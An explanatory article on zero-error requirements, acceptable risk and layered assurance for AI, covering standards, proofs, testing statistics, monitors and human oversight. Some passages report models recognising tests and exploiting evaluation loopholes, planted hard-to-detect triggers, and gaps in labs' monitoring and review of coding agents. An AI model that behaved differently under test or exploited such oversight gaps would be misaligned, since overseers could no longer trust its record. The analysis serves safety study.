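# Layered assurance and acceptable risk as alternatives to zero-error requirements for AI systems

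## What zero error, acceptable risk and layered assurance mean

A zero-error requirement is a demand that an AI system never fail, or that its makers prove it cannot fail, before anyone may use it. In the main alternative, which comes from safety engineering, a responsible body sets an acceptable level of risk, and the operator keeps the system below that level with several safeguards, each of which is expected to fail occasionally. Airlines and chemical plants have long worked this way. People disagree about whether AI should, most sharply when the possible harms are irreversible.

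In November 2026 Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired Israeli general and defence scientist, argued against requiring zero error from AI in a Jerusalem Post opinion article, *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*. He argues that much of the debate rests on the expectation that someone can guarantee AI will never cause harm, a standard that no major technology or human being has met. He compares AI to cars. Early rules required a person to walk ahead of the vehicle to warn pedestrians, and seat belts, airbags, traffic law and better roads followed over a century. People still die in crashes, and society accepts this on condition that efforts to reduce the deaths continue. He says that requiring "proof of absolute safety" before anyone develops or deploys a learning system amounts to demanding that the technology stop. He still wants limits on what AI agents (systems that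 carry out tasks on their own) can reach, monitoring, means to intervene, and clear responsibility when something goes wrong.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks, like Ben-Israel, that perfect safety is out of reach. In a passage that Berlinski quotes in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, he writes that the best to hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100 percent safe AI", and that this is not enough where the existence of humanity is at stake. Whereas Ben-Israel concludes that society should accept some risk and manage it, Yampolskiy concludes that governments should consider moratoriums and partial bans, although he also thinks that safety research makes AI safer in proportion to the effort. The car analogy only partly resolves this disagreement, because car crashes happen one at a time and engineers could learn from them, but nobody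 would be left to learn from an AI failure that ended in extinction.

### Three demands that share a name

"Zero error" can mean a legal duty, a political demand or a mathematical guarantee, and an argument against one often does not apply to the others.

A legal duty of zero error would require that an AI system's data or output contain no errors. The EU AI Act comes close in its wording on training data, but it asks for freedom from errors only "to the best extent possible". Liability for errors is different from such a duty, though the two are easily confused. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be held liable for what the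 chatbot told him. The ruling made Air Canada answer for the mistake but did not order it to run an error-free chatbot. Medicine treats doctors similarly. In Fronteras Desk's *A prescription for better AI in medicine*, the bioethicist Melissa McCradden points out that doctors are held to a standard of reasonableness, meaning they must have good reasons for each decision, and a reasonable decision can still turn out wrong.

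The political demand is for proof of safety, or at least official approval, before AI systems are used. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, is one version. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed certain laws. These must include laws under which the federal government reviews AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The bill does not define "safe", so whether it requires zero error depends on how the word is read. American drug regulation also uses the phrase "safe and effective", and its regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits outweigh them. On that reading, the bill is compatible with acceptable risk, and a public reviewer would judge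 which risks are acceptable. If "safe" means that no threat remains, the bill sets a zero-error requirement.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators have a bill with a similar aim. The Sanders–Casar summary does not specify any evidence that would lift the ban on superintelligence. By contrast, the Superintelligence Statement, a public appeal that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua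 Bengio support, would end its prohibition once there was broad scientific consensus about safety and strong public support. Ben-Israel's complaint that demanding proof amounts to demanding a stop has little force against Sanders and Casar, because they want to stop this class of system.

Some positions fall in between. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation with independent safety testing, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. His plan requires evidence before a model is used, but the evidence doesn't have to show that the model is perfect. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he opposes a ban.

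In computer science, a mathematical guarantee is a proof by logical deduction that every possible run of a program has a property an engineer has written down, including runs that nobody has tried. Moshe Vardi of Rice University pioneered ways of using logic to prove that computer systems work correctly, as Shapira notes in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*. The proof covers only the written property. A programmer could prove that a dose-checking program never passes a dose above the maximum in the hospital's table, but the proof would not cover a wrong number in the table or a patient's weight that a nurse had mistyped. A senator who asks for proof may mean something like drug approval, while an engineer may think of a theorem.

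### Safety as a limit on risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, they tell the people who draft safety standards what the word "safety" should mean: "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The British Standards Institution, in its entry for *PD ISO/IEC GUIDE 51:2014* (2014), lists that edition as current. The definition depends on several others:

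- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- **Risk** combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
- **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.
- **Tolerable risk** is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" as a synonym. In policy, an acceptable risk is a level that some responsible body has decided to permit.

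ISO/IEC already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" in the first edition of the guide, so this idea is not a recent concession to industry. The entry *safety* (2023) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, applies the same idea to electrical energy storage, with a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

ISO/IEC observe that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding and advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Yet this stricter sense also has some official standing. A glossary on a website of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes an American definition of safety as "freedom from those conditions that can cause death, injury", illness or damage. Read literally, that definition would exclude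 every ladder. The same glossary also defines safety in terms of unacceptable risk. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI system can therefore disagree about whether it is safe because they are using different definitions.

The method of combining probability and severity matters most for rare disasters. The simplest is to multiply them to get expected harm. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of size 1,000 are equal, at 0.001. A hospital or a government might still permit the smaller, more likely harm and refuse the larger one, especially if the larger one is permanent. ISO/IEC do not prescribe multiplication, and they want whoever sets a limit to state what is acceptable for both probability and severity.

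By that measure, some talk of accepting risk is empty. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico in autumn 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He did not elaborate, according to Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis? Mass Extinction?'*, and Sanders asked him whether he meant tens of millions of lost jobs, a surveillance state, a financial crisis or extinction. Altman had given neither a probability nor a severity, so there was no stated risk for anyone to accept or reject. Anyone who favours acceptable risk over zero error needs to answer Sanders's question.

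It is also unsettled who decides what level of risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC list several things that can settle the level, including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. They add that the level must be reviewed when technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. In practice, a regulator, a legislature or a company decides. A legal advice article on Mondaq, written for health-care companies among others, advises each organisation to define its own acceptable residual risk, because a plan that only promises to "minimize risks" can end up eliminating them "along with any benefits". It suggests comparing the risk with that of the alternative, such as another technology or a person doing the same work. This is sensible advice for a company's internal use, but it does not answer the charge Sanders made in the Senate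 on 2 December 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports him as saying that critics who call him alarmist want the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies. When the people who bear a risk are not the people who profit from it, the choice of who sets the acceptable level is as contentious as the level itself.

### Layers with holes in them

A layer is a safeguard that can prevent, detect, limit or repair a harm when other safeguards fail. Defence in depth is the engineering principle of using several layers so that no single failure causes the harm.

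ISO/IEC rank safeguards by priority. Designers should first remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself. If that is not enough, they should add guards and protective devices, and then tell users about the risks that remain. Design comes first because experience shows that "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated" and that users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk can create another.

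The most widely used picture of layered assurance comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how accidents happen in complex organisations. It compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. Some holes are slips that people make on the day, and others are weaknesses that designers or managers left long before. Harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up, so a slice with holes is still useful if its holes are not in the same places as those of its neighbours. When one cause opens a hole in two or more slices at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Reason's picture contains no numbers, so it can't show how many slices are enough.

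### A hospital example

An invented case will make the later arguments easier to follow. All of its numbers are made up; they describe no real hospital.

A hospital uses an AI system to draft a million prescriptions a year. A second program checks each draft against the patient's record for wrong doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist then reviews the draft and can change or reject it. The hospital also tracks how often the second program and the pharmacists flag problems. If that rate rises above a set level, the AI stops drafting and doctors write prescriptions by hand until someone finds the cause. Writing by hand is the fallback, a safer mode that takes over when the system fails or operates outside its limits.

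Under a zero-error requirement, none of the million prescriptions may harm a patient through a mistake. Even a very low error rate of one in a million would break this rule about once a year. Under an acceptable-risk requirement, the hospital or its regulator specifies how many errors of each severity may reach patients in a year, and the layers must keep errors within those limits.

The layers act at different points. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. The hospital can reduce exposure by design, for instance by not letting the AI draft chemotherapy prescriptions. Better drafting makes the hazardous event, a wrong prescription, less frequent. The second program and the pharmacist improve the chance of catching a wrong draft before the patient takes the drug. The fallback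 doesn't help a patient whose wrong prescription has already passed both checks, but it limits how many more errors follow from the same fault. It also has drawbacks, since doctors who order by hand are slower and make mistakes of their own.

### Having layers and knowing that they suffice

On paper this hospital has defence in depth, but that does not show that its patients are safe in the sense of Guide 51. The second program may use the same faulty drug table as the AI, in which case both will miss the same wrong dose. The pharmacist may approve four hundred drafts a day and have stopped reading them closely. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The article on Mondaq says that a human "in the loop" has to monitor the tool actively and feel free to overrule it, not just tick a box or passively observe.

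Layered assurance therefore means the layers together with evidence that their combination keeps residual risk at an acceptable level. ISO/IEC ask for such evidence by telling drafters to include guidance on validating safeguards, with test methods for their effectiveness and a record of the risk assessment. The hospital would plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the second program catches, then do the same with the pharmacists working at their normal pace. It would also check whether the program and the pharmacists miss the same errors, and rehearse the return to manual ordering, since doctors who have not written a prescription unaided for two years may do it badly.

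Engineers present this material in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's safety case would begin with the claim that fewer than the permitted number of harmful errors reach patients each year. It would break that claim into smaller ones about each layer and about how the layers fail together, and support each with test results or records. A critic can then challenge a particular step. The case holds only for the stated use, so the hospital would need to make a new one if it moved the system from adult wards to a children's ward.

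The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, took a similar position in the framework for clinical AI agents that it released in October 2026. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the framework's central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". In the non-binding framework, the association asks providers to review AI more rigorously when failure would have worse consequences, and to keep reassessing both the evidence and what the AI is allowed to do.

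Evidence of this kind is harder to get for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable safety testing before release has become more difficult, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model, unlike a drug table, behaves differently when it is being tested, its developer can collect many favourable results that are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Its safety case then has to rely more on monitoring in use and on layers that would still work if the test results were misleading.

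## What proofs and statistics say about guaranteeing zero error

A mathematical proof covers every run of a program, so it is the natural demand when any error would be intolerable. Mathematicians have known since 1953 that no method can supply such a proof for every program. Later results establish limits on what language models and testing can achieve, though each limit is narrower than people often assume.

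### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never printing a lethal dose. The theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard argument, which can be illustrated with a program that might print a lethal dose. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether some program M stops on a given input. She writes a second program that runs M on that input and then prints a lethal dose if M finishes. The second program is dangerous if and only if M stops. A perfect safety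 checker would therefore reveal whether M stops, and no procedure can do that for every M.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but many individual programs are easy to check, such as one that always prints the same safe dose. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude that engineers should build systems from a few components proven to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, instead of trying to certify arbitrary models after training. This method can produce infinitely many systems that provably have the property.

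The preprint of that paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), includes a case where checking is possible in principle. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops, so if its inputs are L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L of them. For a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image at 8 bits per pixel, L is 8,192 and the number of possible images has nearly 2,500 digits. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, but no computer could finish it.

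Melo and colleagues also describe an easier approach. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. Every final output therefore passes the judge's check, whatever the model produces. The combined system may be less accurate than the model alone, and they say the main difficulty is writing a judge that detects harm. The guarantee can also fail when engineers run the model in an open-ended loop, as they do with agents, because the loop may never produce a final output to check. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee.

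Researchers disagree about how widely Rice's theorem applies. Contrary to earlier work, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. If he is right, a general test for such traits may be possible. Even if he is wrong, engineers can prove properties of the particular system they have built.

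### Lower bounds on language-model errors

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that every language model must sometimes hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible but false statement. Their argument can be pictured as a table with all models of the kinds now in use down the side and all possible questions along the top. They construct a set of right answers by working down the diagonal, so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all models earlier in the table, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

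The proof constructs this truth specifically to contradict the models in the table, and nobody has shown that the facts of pharmacology or tax law are like that. The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and that models learn only from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge such as a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still conclude that nobody can use language models automatically in safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as guardrails or human control. The theorem gives no error rate, so this conclusion does not follow from it, though it may be good advice.

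In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. This is consistent with Xu's theorem, because a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions, such as all those longer than a million pages, and never receive one. Neither theorem establishes how much data would be enough for a hospital.

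Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do derive a rate. Their result concerns base models, which are models straight after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They begin with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones from an even mix. Any base model can do this sorting if it accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Mistakes in sorting therefore imply mistakes in writing:

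error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

For birthdays the ratio in brackets is tiny, because 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so a base model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Their result extends the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know".

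Developers can escape the bound by giving up calibration. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, so Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They attribute the errors of finished products partly to how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

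### What a clean test record supports

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can count its failures. Suppose that it fails on each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

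For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300,000 clean trials, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. She can never claim it is zero, because 3/n is above zero however large n is. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. The hospital described earlier would need three million consecutive prescriptions without a harmful error, or three years' work, to support a rate of one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give a failure probability below one in a billion per hour as an example target for critical systems. Supporting that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would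 still take 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued on such grounds that testing cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found similar limits for software that must almost never fail.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need almost 14 years to drive that far. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet's overall crash rate can be measured much sooner.

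People easily overstate what a failure-free record shows. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a car which has driven a million miles without a test driver intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. That record gives only 63% confidence in the claim, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention.

These calculations also assume that the trials resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier miles were driven in different traffic conditions. A software update causes a similar problem, since the earlier miles were driven with the old version.

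Attackers also break the assumption, because they don't choose inputs at random. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker who finds one prompt in a billion that works can send it a thousand times. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone with access to a model could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it.

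Models that recognise tests pose a harder problem still, and Bengio and colleagues found that such models are increasingly common. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, 300,000 clean trials are no better evidence of how it will behave after release than the first few. Testers would instead need trials that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence about its internal workings.

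### Misses and false alarms

If neither proof nor testing can show that a model makes no errors, an operator might try to catch every error with a filter. A filter can miss a bad output or block a good one, and making it stricter to reduce misses usually means it blocks more good outputs.

Suppose that 1,000 of the hospital's million drafts a year contain a harmful error. The second program gives each draft a suspicion score and holds back every draft above a cut-off. Scores for good and bad drafts both follow bell curves of the same width, and the average bad draft scores three standard deviations higher than the average good one. (All these figures are invented.) By choosing the cut-off, the hospital chooses a row of this table:

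| Share of bad drafts missed | Bad drafts missed per year | Good drafts held back per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 67 | 67,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 535,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000 years | 959,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 999,000 (all) |

The last row is the zero-error requirement. The hospital meets it by switching the AI off, which brings back the errors of ordering by hand. A better filter makes the trade-off between missing bad drafts and holding back good ones much less severe. If the averages for good and bad drafts were six standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them would miss one or two bad drafts a year and hold back about 1,350 good ones. The trade-off disappears only where good and bad cases do not overlap, as with a rule against doses above a fixed maximum.

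Language models face the same choice when they decide whether to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of questions answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions with no supporting evidence, all of which the model was supposed to decline. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered all of them at first. With an added instruction, it declined all of them and got a perfect score, as would a program that declines every question.

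Kalai and colleagues propose making the trade-off explicit by telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if p is above t. A wrong answer loses 9 points when t is 0.9 and 999 points when t is 0.999. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and a model that is never completely certain does best by always answering "I don't know". Choosing t below 1 therefore means accepting some errors. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the use and the users.

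### The case for guarantees

A clean test record is poor protection against an opponent cleverer than the testers, especially if the first failure could leave no chance to recover. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argue that proof still works against such an opponent, because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

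Their plan relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. A checker for one widely used system of formal mathematics takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and trust only the checker. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would reject unsafe orders. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the AI only has to prove the safety of a program it wrote itself, and it can discard any program it can't prove safe.

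Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a hostile AI may find. But failing to find a proof does not show that a violation exists. Engineers may have missed the proof, or the shortest one may be too long for any computer to write down.

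They concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They hope that AI will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, but nobody had done this for a large model when they wrote. Their main example of verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system, which they say took people "gargantuan effort". They also compare their scheme to drug approval, although drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials rather than requiring proofs.

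Both men also co-wrote a more flexible proposal, the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verifier may provide either a full proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee, while standardised tests reach only level 2. The specification would encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

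This is a demand for stronger evidence about an acceptable level of risk, which can be above zero. The paper's own precedent fits that reading. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The idea has since gained some institutional support. Bloomfield and Rushby link it to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and treat it as an exception among safety plans that otherwise offer only weak assurance. Proof-finding was also improving quickly before the proposal appeared. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, automated provers proved 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. But some risk would remain even if a machine could find every proof instantly.

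### What a proof leaves uncovered

Much of that risk comes from the specification. No one has a formal definition of harmful advice, and whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. Engineers can specify something measurable instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a powerful system optimising for that measure may satisfy it while doing harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They trace all the failures to the requirements or the steps that produced them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in engineering critical systems and find only three of them in guaranteed safe AI. The missing steps include searching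 for hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with them, which they consider among the hardest and most failure-prone.

The world model can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. They reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

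Some critics doubt that any such model could be good enough. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a passage reproduced in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are accurate enough in the conditions where today's AI operates, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This addresses the objection about physics but helps less with human behaviour, which they accept may be impossible to model both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest proving safety for a range of possible human behaviour, which makes the proof more robust but harder to obtain.

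Finally, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware they run on, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware with its own proofs, and chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. They admit that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that self-erasing hardware gives attackers a new way to disable a system.

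Proof is most practical for small parts with a narrow job. It is much easier to specify that nobody can log in without a valid password, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens, than that a chatbot does no harm. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guarding an AI model with simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered to a high standard, because they consider a near-complete understanding of the model infeasible. This approach is limited in self-driving cars, where a guard has to recognise other vehicles and usually needs machine learning to do so.

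## How layers work and how to calculate what they add

Engineers can build four kinds of layer around an AI system. Redundant checks test its output before anyone relies on it. Monitoring checks for signs of trouble while the system runs. Human oversight lets a person approve, review or halt what the system does, and a fallback takes over when it has to stop. The protection these layers add depends heavily on whether they fail in the same cases.

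Some AI components need few layers. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives three ways to justify using an AI component. Engineers can show that no output it could produce would cause a hazard, that other parts of the system prevent its errors from doing harm, or that it removes larger risks than it creates. For example, if a cooling valve physically cannot open past a safe flow rate, nobody has to judge whether the AI chose the right setting. Adelard notes that a random number generator could control that valve just as safely, so engineers must still show that the AI is worth having. In most systems, though, a wrong output could plausibly do harm, so something else has to prevent that harm.

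### Redundant checks

A fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, is the cheapest check. It is predictable, but it covers only the errors that someone thought of. A second AI model can catch errors that nobody listed, although engineers understand its workings no better than those of the model it checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarded systems, in which a simple guard is responsible for preventing hazards and engineers shield it from faults elsewhere in the system. The safety argument then depends on the guard and needs few or no assumptions about the AI. If the guard needs AI, a simpler guard monitors it, and so on down to a component that engineers have built and verified conventionally. In a delivery robot, for example, a learned planner might choose the route, a separately trained detector look for pedestrians, and a bumper switch wired to the brakes stop the wheels on contact.

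A simple guard also needs less testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n hours without failure at about 50%. If the engineers already have strong reasons to believe that the design contains no dangerous faults, the same record justifies confidence in about 10n more hours. They could then use 10,000 hours of testing to justify confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, and use the first year's record to support confidence in the second. This reduction in testing may not apply to AI components, because nobody understands them well enough to have such reasons.

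Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that conventional software can check some solutions that only AI can generate. Drawing up a school timetable takes ingenuity, but a short program can confirm that no teacher has two classes at once. Adelard adds that engineers can test a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation of the real plant. With a good enough check, even an AI that fails most of the time can be useful for design work, because it has to produce only one good design.

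A chatbot's advice has no such test, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the checker to use AI too. They ask that it differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. Reliability is hard to demonstrate in open-ended work because measuring it requires a definition of a correct answer.

### Monitoring

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks that the AI is working in the conditions its makers intended. Temperature is easy to check, but whether a photograph has "adequate lighting" is harder because the term has no simple definition. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to spot unfamiliar inputs, and suggests changing the surroundings where possible, for instance by adding lamps. A health monitor examines the AI's internal state, including any confidence value it reports. Adelard warns engineers not to treat these values as probabilities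 or use them in reliability calculations. A behaviour monitor compares the AI's outputs with limits that engineers know to be safe.

Engineers want those limits to keep the AI where it is both safe and works well. Narrow limits are easier to guard but give up some of the benefits of using AI, while wide limits leave the monitor less time to notice that the system is approaching the edge and to act. Adelard thinks that for a fully autonomous agent, probably nobody could list all the possible sequences of actions, let alone the safe ones. A monitor could then react only after the system had entered an unsafe state.

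Monitoring also needs reliable records and a rule for what happens after an alarm. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where they can't later be changed, and using a live monitor that can page an employee and pause a training run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under its August rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A real breach could still continue for an hour after the first sign of it. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models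 it covers.

### Human oversight

People can approve an action before the AI takes it, review it afterwards, or halt the system. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents have channels for all three, with alerts when people need to step in. They also attach automated checks to each stage of an agent's work: filters on what it reads, tests of its plan against fixed constraints, permission gates when it acts, and logs throughout.

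Prior approval is the only one of the three that can stop a harmful action before it begins, but it slows everything down. It also depends on whether the person can recognise a bad proposal. Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to do this, since companies may adopt AI to get through more work or to employ less skilled staff. Operators can come to trust the AI on hard cases because it did well on easy ones, or disregard advice they should take because it made early mistakes on tasks that seem simple.

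Later review causes less delay but works only if someone can still undo the action. In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing their internal coding agents' work after each session had ended, in OpenAI's case about 30 minutes later, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). A warning could therefore arrive after colleagues had merged the code. By October, OpenAI was checking its internal coding agents at the end of every turn, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

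The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found that reviewers read the agent's explanation of what it did and why, and tend to accept it. This makes reviewers less independent than they appear on an organisation chart. Reading the code before the explanation would probably help.

The power to halt a system is useful only if someone clearly holds it. The researchers found no named person or team in the companies' public documents with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that approval. The companies may have assigned these powers internally.

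### Fallbacks

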